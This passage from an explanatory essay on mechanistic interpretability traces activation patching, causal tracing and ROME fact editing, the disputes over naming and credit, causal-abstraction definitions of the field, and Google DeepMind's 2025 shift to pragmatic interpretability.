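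In the same month, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used a swap for a different purpose in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They studied whether BERT had learned how negation reverses an inference. For example, "dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance". A short program can solve all 2,678 of their examples by working out which of two words is more general, storing the result, and reversing it if the sentence contains "not". They wanted to know whether BERT also stored and used this intermediate result.

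They replaced the activation at one place in the network on one example with the activation at the same place on another example, and called this an interchange intervention. If that place stores the program's intermediate result, BERT's answer should change exactly when the program's answer would change if someone overwrote its stored result. For instance, the inference from "not trees" to "not elms" is valid. Inserting the activation from an example that goes from "pugs" to "dogs" should make BERT reject that inference, because "pugs" to "dogs" goes from specific to general, which is invalid under negation.

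They chose the most promising of 36 places and tried every pair of examples there, about seven million swaps. Within four groups of examples, BERT matched the program on every swap. The largest group had 98 examples, less than 4% of the set. If the swaps had changed the output at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸, so chance can't explain the result. The researchers concluded that BERT implemented the rule at least partially. They had not searched for every possible group, so BERT may follow the rule on larger ones.

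In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) made this into a general method and tied it to the formal theory of causal abstraction. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, where a researcher thinks one location stores the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They also applied the method to difficult logical inferences, on which a BERT-based model got 88% right and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. From the swaps, they found that the BERT-based model partly followed the causal structure they had proposed, but they found no sign of it in the LSTM.

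Mediation analysis and interchange interventions both copy an activation from one run to another. Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component, while an interchange intervention tests a guess about what the component stores, and that guess can fail on any single pair of inputs. A head could restore 75% of a score for many reasons, but an interchange intervention is unlikely to produce the predicted answer of 12 by accident.

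### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find where a language model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They used GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and ran it three times on each fact:

1. In the clean run, the model read the prompt normally and the researchers saved its activations.
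2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they kept the noise but put back one saved activation, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

They called this causal tracing. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points (the average total effect). Restoring the activation after layer 15, at the last word of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 points (the average indirect effect), or about 47% of the loss. The multilayer perceptrons contributed more to this recovery than attention did, with a peak of 6.6 points compared with 1.6 at the same word.

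Recovering a fact by restoring an activation does not show that the nearby weights store it, so Meng and colleagues tried to change the fact by editing those weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix in a perceptron, *W*, as a memory that maps a key *k*, representing the subject, to a value *v* = *Wk*, representing what the model recalls about the subject.

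To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first computed a key *k*\* for "Space Needle" by averaging over 50 short random texts that ended with the name. They then searched for a value *v*\* that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing much of what it predicted after "Space Needle is a". Finally they replaced *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

where *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying by *k*\* makes the fraction cancel, so *Ŵk*\* = *Wk*\* + *v*\* − *Wk*\* = *v*\*, and the matrix now returns the new value for the Space Needle. Of all the changes to *W* that achieve this, the formula picks the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least.

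Meng and colleagues tested the edit on 7,500 false facts. The edited model nearly always rated the false answer more likely than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary retraining of one layer also implanted the false facts, but it lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

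Edits worked best at the last word of the subject's name and in the middle layers, where causal tracing had also found its strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood how the model stores facts as well as where. The edits support a role for those layers, but "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" needed separate edits, so what a person would regard as one fact is at least two in the model.

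### The name that stuck

Nanda's glossary listed the technique as activation patching in December 2022. In September 2023, Zhang and Nanda wrote that it was also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, causal mediation analysis and representation denoising. They called it a standard tool but found that papers tended to differ in how they altered the prompt and measured the result, so they tested whether these choices mattered.

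The way the input is corrupted can change the results of activation patching a good deal. Zhang and Nanda repeated Meng and colleagues' search for where GPT-2 XL stores facts, but replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise to it. The clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. The peak with noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored at once. They thought that noise might push the model into states it never normally enters and so break its usual mechanisms. They didn't conclude that the original peak was an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacing words gave the sharper peak. Still, their result weakens claims about where a fact is stored that rely on causal tracing alone.

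On the Mary and John task, noise and word replacement identified different heads. With noise, one head that helps the model notice a repeated name appeared to harm the model's performance. When effects were measured by the difference in logits, both methods found only one of the three main name movers. Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the full circuit required path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

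The choice of measure can change the size of an effect too. If "Mary" and "John" were the only two possible answers in the earlier example, scores of 3.0, −1.0 and 2.0 would give "Mary" probabilities of about 95%, 27% and 88%. The head would then restore about 90% of the difference in probability, but only 75% of the difference in logits. Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference, partly because probability can miss components that lower the score of the right answer.

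The main versions compare as follows.

| Name | Researchers | What they replaced | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Neuron activations and attention weights | Change in the ratio of two pronouns' probabilities | 10 of 144 heads matched the effect of all of them |
| Interchange intervention | Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | The activation at one word in one layer | Whether the answer matched a program's | Full agreement within a group of 98 examples |
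| Interchange intervention | Geiger and colleagues, 2021 | Activations matched to the steps of a causal model | Whether the answer matched the causal model's | BERT partly followed the model and the LSTM did not |
| Causal tracing | Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Corrupted activations, with their clean values | Recovered probability of the right answer | 8.7 of 18.6 points recovered at layer 15 |
| Activation patching | Zhang and Nanda, 2023 | Activations of heads and perceptrons | Share of the logit difference restored, among others | Results depended on how the prompt was altered |

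### Did earlier work go uncited?

The complaints about mechanistic interpretability that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote include at least three different accusations, though they are often treated as one charge of rebranding. Yonatan Belinkov complained in 2023 that a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on models' representations ignored earlier work. Michael Saxon wrote more generally of a "contingent" of people studying language models who don't engage meaningfully with research published by ACL.

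Neither complaint concerns activation patching, where researchers have a good record of citing earlier work. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing on their first page as a use of causal mediation analysis, citing both Pearl and Vig and colleagues. Belinkov co-wrote both the 2020 study of gender bias and the 2022 study of facts, so he was not being ignored. The 2020 paper on negation describes the findings of Vig and colleagues. Wang and colleagues credited Vig and colleagues when they presented path patching, and Zhang and Nanda cited them in their abstract.

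The clearest lapse is in Nanda's glossary, which credited activation patching to the ROME paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe corrected this in a footnote, naming Vig and colleagues and the 2020 paper by Geiger, Richardson and Potts as the first to apply the technique to neural networks. The error was easy to discover because the ROME paper mentions the earlier work in its introduction. But the glossary was written for newcomers, who were the least likely to know the history and perhaps the least likely to check.

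On the evidence about patching, the charge is wrong about the research papers but right about one influential reference work. It is more plausible for the field as a whole, because several well-informed people made it independently about different work. Nobody has counted how often the newer papers omit a relevant precedent, so we can't tell whether they do so more often than papers in other fast-growing areas.

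### Did an old method get a new name?

Other critics accused the newcomers of rediscovering existing work. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Tim Davidson described watching the community "rediscover" that models can arrange concepts in curved shapes, and Shauli Ravfogel pointed to specific work "published in the past". Yoav Artzi said that one reported ability was probably not new, recalling an example about Florida from a 2014 paper, but added that current models probably do it much better. Only Andreas was clearly talking about a method. A finding can be old even when the method is new, and researchers often have good reason to reproduce an old finding on a much larger model.

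Activation patching is a better example of renaming than the ones these critics gave. The share of the score that a patch restores is the indirect effect divided by the total effect in causal mediation analysis. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes causal tracing as "essentially causal mediation analysis" applied to a model's internal states. Zhang and Nanda treated the names as interchangeable.

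It is less clear that mechanistic interpretability researchers were the ones who renamed NLP's method, because NLP researchers also renamed it repeatedly. Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced the term "interchange intervention" at BlackboxNLP, the older community's main workshop, and Belinkov, a founder of that workshop, was on the team that introduced "causal tracing". By the time Zhang and Nanda listed the synonyms, researchers with roots in NLP had given the procedure three names in two years.

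Some of the new names also came with changes to the method. Geiger and colleagues added a prediction of the exact output, Meng and colleagues added the noise and the restoration, and Wang and colleagues restricted the swap to chosen routes through the network. Even these changes have precedents. Pearl's 2001 paper defined effects along particular paths, and Meng and colleagues cited it when they froze the perceptrons to measure how much of an effect passed through them. Vig and colleagues also acknowledged borrowing their method. They described their contribution as bringing mediation analysis to deep language models, where they thought nobody had used it to measure direct and indirect effects.

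The change of name probably had a drawback. Mediation analysis has separate terms for direct and indirect effects, which raises the question of whether they add up to the total. The term "activation patching" describes what the researcher does with the activations and doesn't raise that question. Restoring a clean activation measures the indirect effect. Disrupting a clean run measures the total effect minus the direct effect, which was 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5 in the example with a backup head. The two measurements agree when the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Vig and colleagues checked whether they did in 2020, so the warning about the two directions of patching in *How to use and interpret activation patching* could have come from the older vocabulary. It would be hard to show that anyone lost much time because of the new name.

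The newer name, "activation patching", has also begun to take on a second meaning. *PatchBench* (2026) applies it to AlphaSteer, AdaSteer, AST and CAST, which appear to be methods for steering a model's behaviour by changing its activations. The benchmark starts from 50 failures for each model tested and checks for collateral damage, including on nearby prompts and a general knowledge test. "Patching" here seems to mean repairing a fault, as it does in software. A search for the term now returns research on both meanings, whereas the older name for the original technique, causal mediation analysis, doesn't have this ambiguity.

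The charge is accurate in that the same basic calculation has gone by several names, and the latest is less informative than the first. But it is a weak accusation, because the researchers mostly said where the idea came from and the older community did much of the renaming.

### Did a whole field get a new name?

Some critics questioned the label "mechanistic interpretability" itself. Nathan Benaich asked in 2024 whether it was just "a sexier way of saying interpretability", and Andreas expressed a similar doubt in his remark about social networks. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, had made a fuller case in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of forum posts from 2023. He argued that people working on interpretability for AI safety had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of research. One of his examples was neurons that mix several features, which others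 had studied as entanglement.

Olah's account of coining the term is the obvious reply to this charge. He recalls using it from around 2018 to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, before anyone had applied mediation analysis to GPT-2. He could not have meant it as a new name for a method the field had not yet used, and nothing suggests he meant it to rename NLP interpretability.

That addresses 2018 but not the period after 2021, when the same people turned to language models and, as Saphra and Wiegreffe argue, continued work NLP researchers were already doing. The best reply for this period is that circuits research explains how parts interact, whereas earlier studies described parts one at a time. Induction heads are the usual example.

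Vig and colleagues had studied combinations of heads too. They compared the effect of changing all heads together with the sum of the effects of changing each one, found differences of 0.7% to 11.3%, and concluded that the heads worked mostly independently. This comparison shows how the heads' effects add up, but it doesn't show one head using what another has written, as the induction head uses the output of the previous-token head. For transformers, then, the advance described in the reply is real.

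Researchers in several traditions, not only the circuits researchers, wanted to know how the parts of a network work together. The 2021 method of Geiger and colleagues tests whether one intermediate result feeds into the next, as the sum of two numbers feeds into the sum of three. Barez and colleagues also see a resemblance between current circuit research and work from the 1990s that extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks. The circuits researchers made studying these interactions their main aim and pursued it in more detail.

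The charge best fits the years after 2022, when the label spread to existing work. Barez and colleagues write that scattered communities "increasingly converged under this term". But researchers whose work was supposedly renamed took part in this. Atticus Geiger helped to organise the first mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML, and Belinkov co-wrote a paper presented there. The communities had overlapped for some time, since an AI alignment grant supported the ROME paper by Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov.

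Geiger and his colleagues later called their theory of causal abstraction "a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability" in the title of a paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe would probably see this as NLP researchers joining the newer conversation, and money and attention may have played a part. The title also claims that a theory developed to test explanations of language models can supply the standard that a definition based on reverse engineering had left unspecified.

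## Proposals for a strict definition

Researchers who work on causal abstraction use the mathematics of causation to decide when a network implements an algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi used the philosophy of science to ask what kind of explanation the field should produce. Both proposals rely on the idea of a causal mechanism.

### What a causal mechanism is

In its simplest sense, a causal mechanism is a function that determines the value of one variable from the values of others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, the values that each can take, and a mechanism for each variable. Suppose someone adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, by adding the first two and then the third. Two mechanisms describe the procedure:

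*s* = *a* + *b*

*o* = *s* + *c*

These equations are causal because they also predict the result of an intervention, which replaces a mechanism with a constant. If someone fixes *s* at 9, *o* becomes 9 + *c*, whatever *a* and *b* are.

A neural network is already a causal model in this sense. Its variables are its activations, and its mechanisms are the formulas that compute each activation from earlier ones. Geiger and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights therefore knows all the low-level causal facts about the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a record of every calculation on one input amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the output it does. They call this the "straightforward explanation" and note that it is neither concise nor illuminating. If causal facts alone were enough, there would be nothing left to explain once training ended. A useful definition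 therefore has to specify when a short, readable causal model is a true account of the full network.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use "mechanism" to mean a chain of causes that leads from an initial cause to a final effect. They trace the idea of a causal chain to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom one event depends causally on another if it would have happened had the other happened, and would not have happened otherwise. In the adding procedure, the function that produces *s* is one mechanism by Geiger and colleagues' definition. For Mueller and colleagues, the mechanism is the whole route from *a* through *s* to *o*, which takes considerably more work to find.

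### Testing a network that adds

In a 2021 example from Geiger and colleagues, a network takes three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, each from 0 to 9, and returns their sum. The hypothesis is that it first adds *a* and *b*, stores the result at a location *L*, and then adds *c*. The outputs alone can't confirm this, because a network that added *b* and *c* first would give the same answers. The researcher therefore runs the network on the base input (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at *L* with the one from the source input (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.

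Getting 12 once isn't enough. In this pair, each source number is larger than the corresponding base number by 3, so a location that stored *b* + *c* or *a* + *c* would also give 12. A less regular source input, such as (4, 6, 9), separates the possibilities:

| What the location stores | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| *b* | 9 | 10 |
| *c* | 9 | 12 |
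| *a* + *b* | 12 | 13 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 16 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 19 |

With ten digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source. If the network matches the algorithm on every pair and passes the same test at the location that carries *c*, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same result. When the match is imperfect, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that come out as predicted.

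The algorithm can still be much simpler than the network. In the network, *c* might affect the activation at *L*, and a probe trained there might detect it. But if the swaps always have the predicted effect, the information about *c* at *L* doesn't influence the answer. Geiger and colleagues regard this as the main advantage over probing, since they could construct a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

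Networks rarely keep a quantity in one convenient place, so researchers often swap a set of directions in the space of activations. Let *h* be the activations on the base input, *h*′ those on the source input, and *R* a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. The new activations are

*h* + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*′ − *R*ᵀ*h*)

This replaces the part of *h* that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. Distributed alignment search finds the directions by adjusting *R* until the swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts, while the network's weights stay fixed.

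Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried this on GPT-2 small, the model in which Wang and colleagues had found the circuit for Mary and John. Pîslar and colleagues first trained the model to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Then, at each of its 12 layers, they looked for directions that encoded each of the seven quantities in the table.

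Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could locate *a*, *b* and *c* separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. In the layers between, the hypothesis that the model had added *a* and *b* fitted better than the hypotheses for the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to *c* when it processes *b*. But none of the three fitted well. They concluded that a given layer can be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

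The hypothesis that the chosen directions held the total, *a* + *b* + *c*, did score perfectly at every layer, but it had almost no content. If researchers replace everything in a layer that affects the answer, they get the source input's answer, however the network calculates it. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measured the strength of a hypothesis, meaning the number of inputs it explains with some internal structure. They combined several algorithms, assigned each input to one of them, and left some inputs unexplained. The more inputs they tried to explain, the less accurate the explanation became. An accuracy score is therefore of little use unless readers also know how much the hypothesis claims.

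### From a test to a definition

Geiger and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as the field that provides "intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications" of a network's opaque details. They use causal abstraction to give "faithful" an exact meaning, and present it as protection against "just-so stories", plausible accounts that have nothing to do with how the model works. The paper's first version, by Geiger, Potts and Icard, was titled *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*. The reference to mechanistic interpretability came later.

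The theory of causal abstraction covers far more than this definition does. Geiger and colleagues describe causal mediation analysis as a special case in which the readable model is a chain of three variables: the input, one component and the output. They also include LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model to the network's behaviour. They treat LIME as a chain of only two variables, the input and the output, so a method can fit the theory without examining a model's internals.

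On their account, an explanation is mechanistic if the algorithm it describes has intermediate steps that correspond to parts of the network. They compare this to cognitive science, where researchers can study the chemistry of the brain, observable behaviour, or the processes in between. The definition excludes LIME but is otherwise easy to meet. One intermediate variable is enough, so showing that a single attention head affects the output would qualify.

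A stricter requirement is a complete path from input to output, and Saphra and Wiegreffe name Geiger's and Mueller's groups as its supporters. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues matched every variable in the algorithm to a place in the adding network: the three inputs, the sum of the first two, the third number as the network carries it forward, and the final answer. A researcher who showed only that changing *L* changes the answer would have found a cause, but could not say what the network does before or after it. A complete path can still leave out most of the network's activations, as long as the algorithm has no missing steps.

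Mueller and colleagues seem to treat completeness as a goal for the field rather than a condition for using its name. They observe that the field does not enforce the causal definition of a mechanism, and they recommend that definition because it makes the field's main challenge precise. The challenge is to recover an algorithm, by which they mean a complete causal graph that explains how the model will generalise. Explaining generalisation is demanding because it concerns inputs nobody has tried. Researchers can check every input to a network that adds three digits, but only a tiny fraction of the sentences a language model might receive.

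### Definition by kind of explanation

Philosophers of science had an account of mechanisms long before anyone applied the word to neural networks. They held that researchers explain a phenomenon by identifying the parts of a system and how those parts are organised and interact to produce it. In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen described this as explaining why a phenomenon occurs by explaining how it occurs.

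Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook applied this tradition to AI in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They argued that studying a trained system as a set of separate problems fails to show how the whole system works, which people need to know to judge its safety. They recommended studying AI with the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to discover how organisms function. Their concern with the whole system resembles Mueller and colleagues' goal of a complete causal graph, but Kästner and Crook started from biology rather than the mathematics of causation.

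Ayonrinde and Jaburi drew on the same literature for their four conditions. Each is easier to understand from the cases it excludes.

A *model-level* explanation covers only the network and leaves out the larger system around it, which in a chatbot may include tools or other networks. The condition excludes attempts to explain a chatbot's answer by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out along the way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this restriction is a historical accident, since people could also give causal explanations of whole systems, and they suggest that a new field might do so.

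An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist. If someone says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen, the explanation is causal but not ontic, because there is no aether. An example from machine learning is a theory by Varma and colleagues that uses the "efficiency" of different circuits to explain grokking, the delayed success that Nanda and colleagues studied with modular addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count efficiency as a hypothesised quantity that might help people make predictions without being a real entity in the network.

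In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, a *causal-mechanistic* explanation must give a complete path from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. For example, a metal rod gets longer when heated because its atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them. The term excludes three other kinds of explanation. Statistical explanations rely on correlation, as when someone predicts ice cream sales from shark attacks, though hot weather or crowded beaches may cause both. Explanations by purpose describe what something is for, such as pumping blood in the case of the heart. Explanations by law appeal to a general rule, for example that the rod expands when heated because all metals do.

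They give no example of what *falsifiable* excludes. One case might be the claim that a layer "helps the model understand context", because almost any experimental result would be compatible with it.

These conditions concern the type of explanation, and an explanation can satisfy all four and still be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a standard of accuracy called explanatory faithfulness. Wang and colleagues had called a circuit faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, which only tests outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation to match the network's activations at every layer. If a network sums *a*, *b* and *c* by adding *a* and *b* first, an explanation that adds *b* and *c* first gets every output right but fails this standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition as their example of success.

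Both proposals reject an algorithm that merely gives the right answers, but they differ in how they handle partial success. Geiger and colleagues offer a score, so researchers can report that an algorithm fits 87% of the time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for a "close" match without fixing a measure. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says people can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". They say the precision needed depends on what the explanation is for.

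### Induction heads, probes and sparse features

Induction heads let a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and copying what followed it. To test this as a causal abstraction, researchers would write the procedure as a small algorithm, with one variable that records which letter came before each position. They could then replace that record with one from another sequence, in which "C" came before the "B", and check whether the induction head stops attending to the "B". In small models, Olsson and colleagues mostly ran tests that removed heads. These show that the heads matter, which is enough for the three-variable chain, but they don't test what each head stores.

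Whether induction heads provide a complete path depends on what they are supposed to explain. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that they don't, because they explain only one part of how the model continues "ABABA". But the record made by the previous-token head, together with the match between query and key, explains with no obvious gap why one head attends to the letter after an earlier "A". A strict definition therefore has to specify the behaviour that needs explaining. Advocates of the complete path mean the model's whole route from input to output, and by that standard induction heads are part of an explanation.

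By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria, induction heads are clearly model-level and falsifiable, and probably ontic, since attention heads are real parts of a network. The condition about gaps is again difficult to meet, especially in large models, where Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by their behaviour and could not fully reverse engineer them.

A probe for truth fits both definitions less well if researchers don't follow it up with experiments. At most, the direction it finds suggests where an algorithm might store a variable. Researchers can test this by swapping activations along that direction. For example, while a model judges "Paris is in France", they could insert the value from "Paris is in Japan" and check whether the model now treats the statement as false.

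Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding to decide whether activations represent a property such as truth. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and inserting the wrong information must cause predictable errors. An ordinary probe tests only the first criterion. Researchers would test the second by removing the information and checking whether the model gets worse at tasks that depend on it. The swap with Japan tests the third.

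Sparse autoencoders are harder to classify. Mueller and colleagues call them correlational, whereas Geiger and colleagues include them among the methods that causal abstraction unifies. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a causal model consists of variables and mechanisms, and a sparse autoencoder provides only candidate variables. It might reveal a feature for bridges and another for San Francisco, but it gives no function that computes one feature from others or determines the next word. Researchers have to find those functions separately, and Mueller and colleagues accept that they can do this with features discovered by correlation.

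It is also unclear whether the features are ontic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. Different designs add further assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not think these assumptions make the features unreal, since all observation depends on some theory. But different teams have found different features in the same model, which is some evidence that the features partly reflect the method. Researchers could defend a particular feature by showing that an explanation using it predicts the effects of new interventions.

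### Would the definitions exclude the field's own founders?

The demand for a complete path would exclude early work such as "Zoom In" and the research on induction heads. "Zoom In" explained how a network detects curves, but it didn't follow every step from pixels to a label such as "dog". It would be odd for a definition to leave out the research for which people adopted the name.

The same standard might also admit much older work. Mueller and colleagues write that David Rumelhart and his co-authors arguably published the first mechanistic interpretability study in 1986, in their paper on backpropagation, the algorithm still used to train neural networks. Rumelhart's team inspected every weight and activation in a small network and checked whether the rules it had learned matched human intuition about the task. They could explain the whole network because it was so small. They did this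 decades before the term existed and, as far as Mueller and colleagues describe it, without interventions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that the label carries no judgement of value. Reading a chatbot's chain of thought may be useful even though it isn't model-level, and they expect that other excluded methods could help too. Still, they think researchers should "refrain from calling daffodils tulips". That is a reasonable rule for writing papers, but their reply is less convincing about the label's effects. Charities have funded work under the name and students have chosen the field as a career, so exclusion could put people at a disadvantage.

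Their definition also relies partly on the community, although they present it as a technical alternative to the view that a science is whatever its practitioners do. They support two of the conditions by saying that active researchers already regard them as necessary, and they justify the restriction to models by how the field happened to develop. If the community turned to whole chatbots, they would lose part of their case for the definition.

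Geiger and colleagues handle the problem of early work better because their test allows degrees. A circuit that covers part of the path can count as an approximate or partial abstraction, and researchers can report how well it fits. But a graded standard does not set a clear boundary for the field. Someone would have to choose a minimum score, and Pîslar and colleagues found that a hypothesis with almost no content can score 100%.

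A more basic worry is that neither definition guarantees that a suitable explanation exists. A network might depend on concepts that no human could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, and they call the conjecture that such concepts are rare or unimportant "Explanatory Optimism". They offer no argument that the conjecture is true. If it is false, their definition would still be clear, but the field could not explain much of what networks do.

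### Can two algorithms fit the same network?

Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, because one can always add useless steps. Swap interventions rule out many of them. For example, a network that starts with *a* and *b* will usually fail a test designed for one that starts with *b* and *c*. But more than one algorithm can pass every swap test.

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. One neuron stores *a*, another stores *b*, and the network does all the addition in its last step. The two neurons hold 1 and 2 on the base input (1, 2, 3), and 4 and 6 on the source input (4, 6, 9). A researcher who wrongly thinks that the network has already added *a* and *b* can replace the base value with the source value along the direction that points equally towards both neurons. This changes the neurons' sum from 3 to 10 but keeps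 their difference the same, so they now hold 4.5 and 5.5. The network then outputs 4.5 + 5.5 + 3 = 13, as it would if the hypothesis were true.

The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, although no step in the network has yet added *a* and *b*. A second researcher could swap only the first neuron, get 9, and confirm equally well that it stores *a*. Both hypotheses score 100%. One clue is that whole-number inputs never produce the values 4.5 and 5.5. Zhang and Nanda had a similar worry about patching with noise, which may push a model into states it never normally enters.

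Distributed alignment search makes the problem more pressing because it chooses directions to fit the hypothesis. Researchers can partly guard against this by scoring the directions on pairs not used in the search. In the toy case, however, new pairs would not help, because the swap works for all of them. The search still cannot make every hypothesis succeed. In GPT-2, for example, Pîslar and colleagues could not find *a* + *b* in the last layer, where only the total remained.

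Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is a unique best explanation to aim for, the "ur-explanation", which is the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Their case that researchers can get close to it adapts the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend the reality of unobservable things such as electrons. If scientific theories were far from the truth, their successful predictions would be a miracle. Similarly, if an explanation predicts a network's activations layer by layer and still holds under interventions, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation did not resemble what the network does.

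This is a good reason to believe that a successful explanation is roughly right, but a weak reason to believe that only one is. In the toy case, both hypotheses succeed because the network stores *a* and *b*, and anything that stores both also contains their sum. The two researchers have described the same numbers in different variables. Which description is better depends on what they want to predict, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept when they discuss precision.

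Causal abstraction can still define the field despite this objection, because researchers can give a faithful simplification without claiming that it is the only one. The objection is more serious for the common claim in papers that someone has found *the* algorithm a network uses. That claim needs a further argument for the choice of variables, which Olah also regarded as arguably the central task.

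### Adoption by 2026

By 2024, few researchers had accepted the requirement of a complete path, and many still defined the field more loosely as reverse engineering. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives a less strict interpretation, in which research on large models aims at approximate causal abstraction. This describes the field's aim more plausibly than its practice, since few studies at the time mentioned causality.

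Causal abstraction has been more successful as a method than as a definition. Pîslar and colleagues adopted it in 2025 as the precise definition of when a network implements an algorithm, but Geiger was a co-author, so this isn't independent support. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (May 2026) uses interchange interventions to study how the language model Llama does addition when it reasons about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year. It relaxes the standard by requiring the algorithm to match the network only on a chosen set of input pairs. This is a sensible compromise because researchers can't test every input to a large model, but the result depends on which pairs they choose.

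Ayonrinde and Jaburi's peer-reviewed definition appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society. It is hard to tell whether other researchers use their four conditions, partly because a study can meet them without mentioning them. Nobody seems to have counted how many papers meet them.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) still described mechanistic interpretability much as Olah had, as careful reverse engineering to find features, circuits and learned algorithms. They called it "largely a qualitative science" that relied more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. They had a stake in saying so, because they proposed that their own theory of how networks learn should help supply the missing foundations. But they also reported steadily growing calls for rigorous foundations, which suggests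 that by then many researchers wanted a stricter standard and had not agreed on one.

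## Google DeepMind's broad definition and the pivot of 2025

Neel Nanda spent years teaching newcomers to reverse engineer neural networks, but by late 2025 he was advising more of them to do something else. On 1 December, he and his team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which they announced that they had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer networks. This wasn't a great surprise, because Wiblin had reported earlier that year, when introducing an interview with Nanda, that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

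### Why the team changed course

The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to turn out well for humanity. They had hoped that a general understanding of networks would help, but in practice had pursued that understanding for its own sake. Near-complete reverse engineering still looked far out of reach.

One obstacle was self-repair, which Wang and colleagues had seen in GPT-2 small when backup heads took over from the ones they switched off. Another was that a chatbot may now write a long chain of reasoning, choose each word partly at random and use other software, so an explanation of one pass through the network covers only a small part of how it reached its answer. Sparse autoencoders had also left much of the activations unexplained. This remainder was not just noise, because researchers found new concepts in it when they made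 the autoencoders larger.

The team had spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations more accurately from fewer features. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024. The scores improved, but nobody knew what they could do with more accurate reconstructions.

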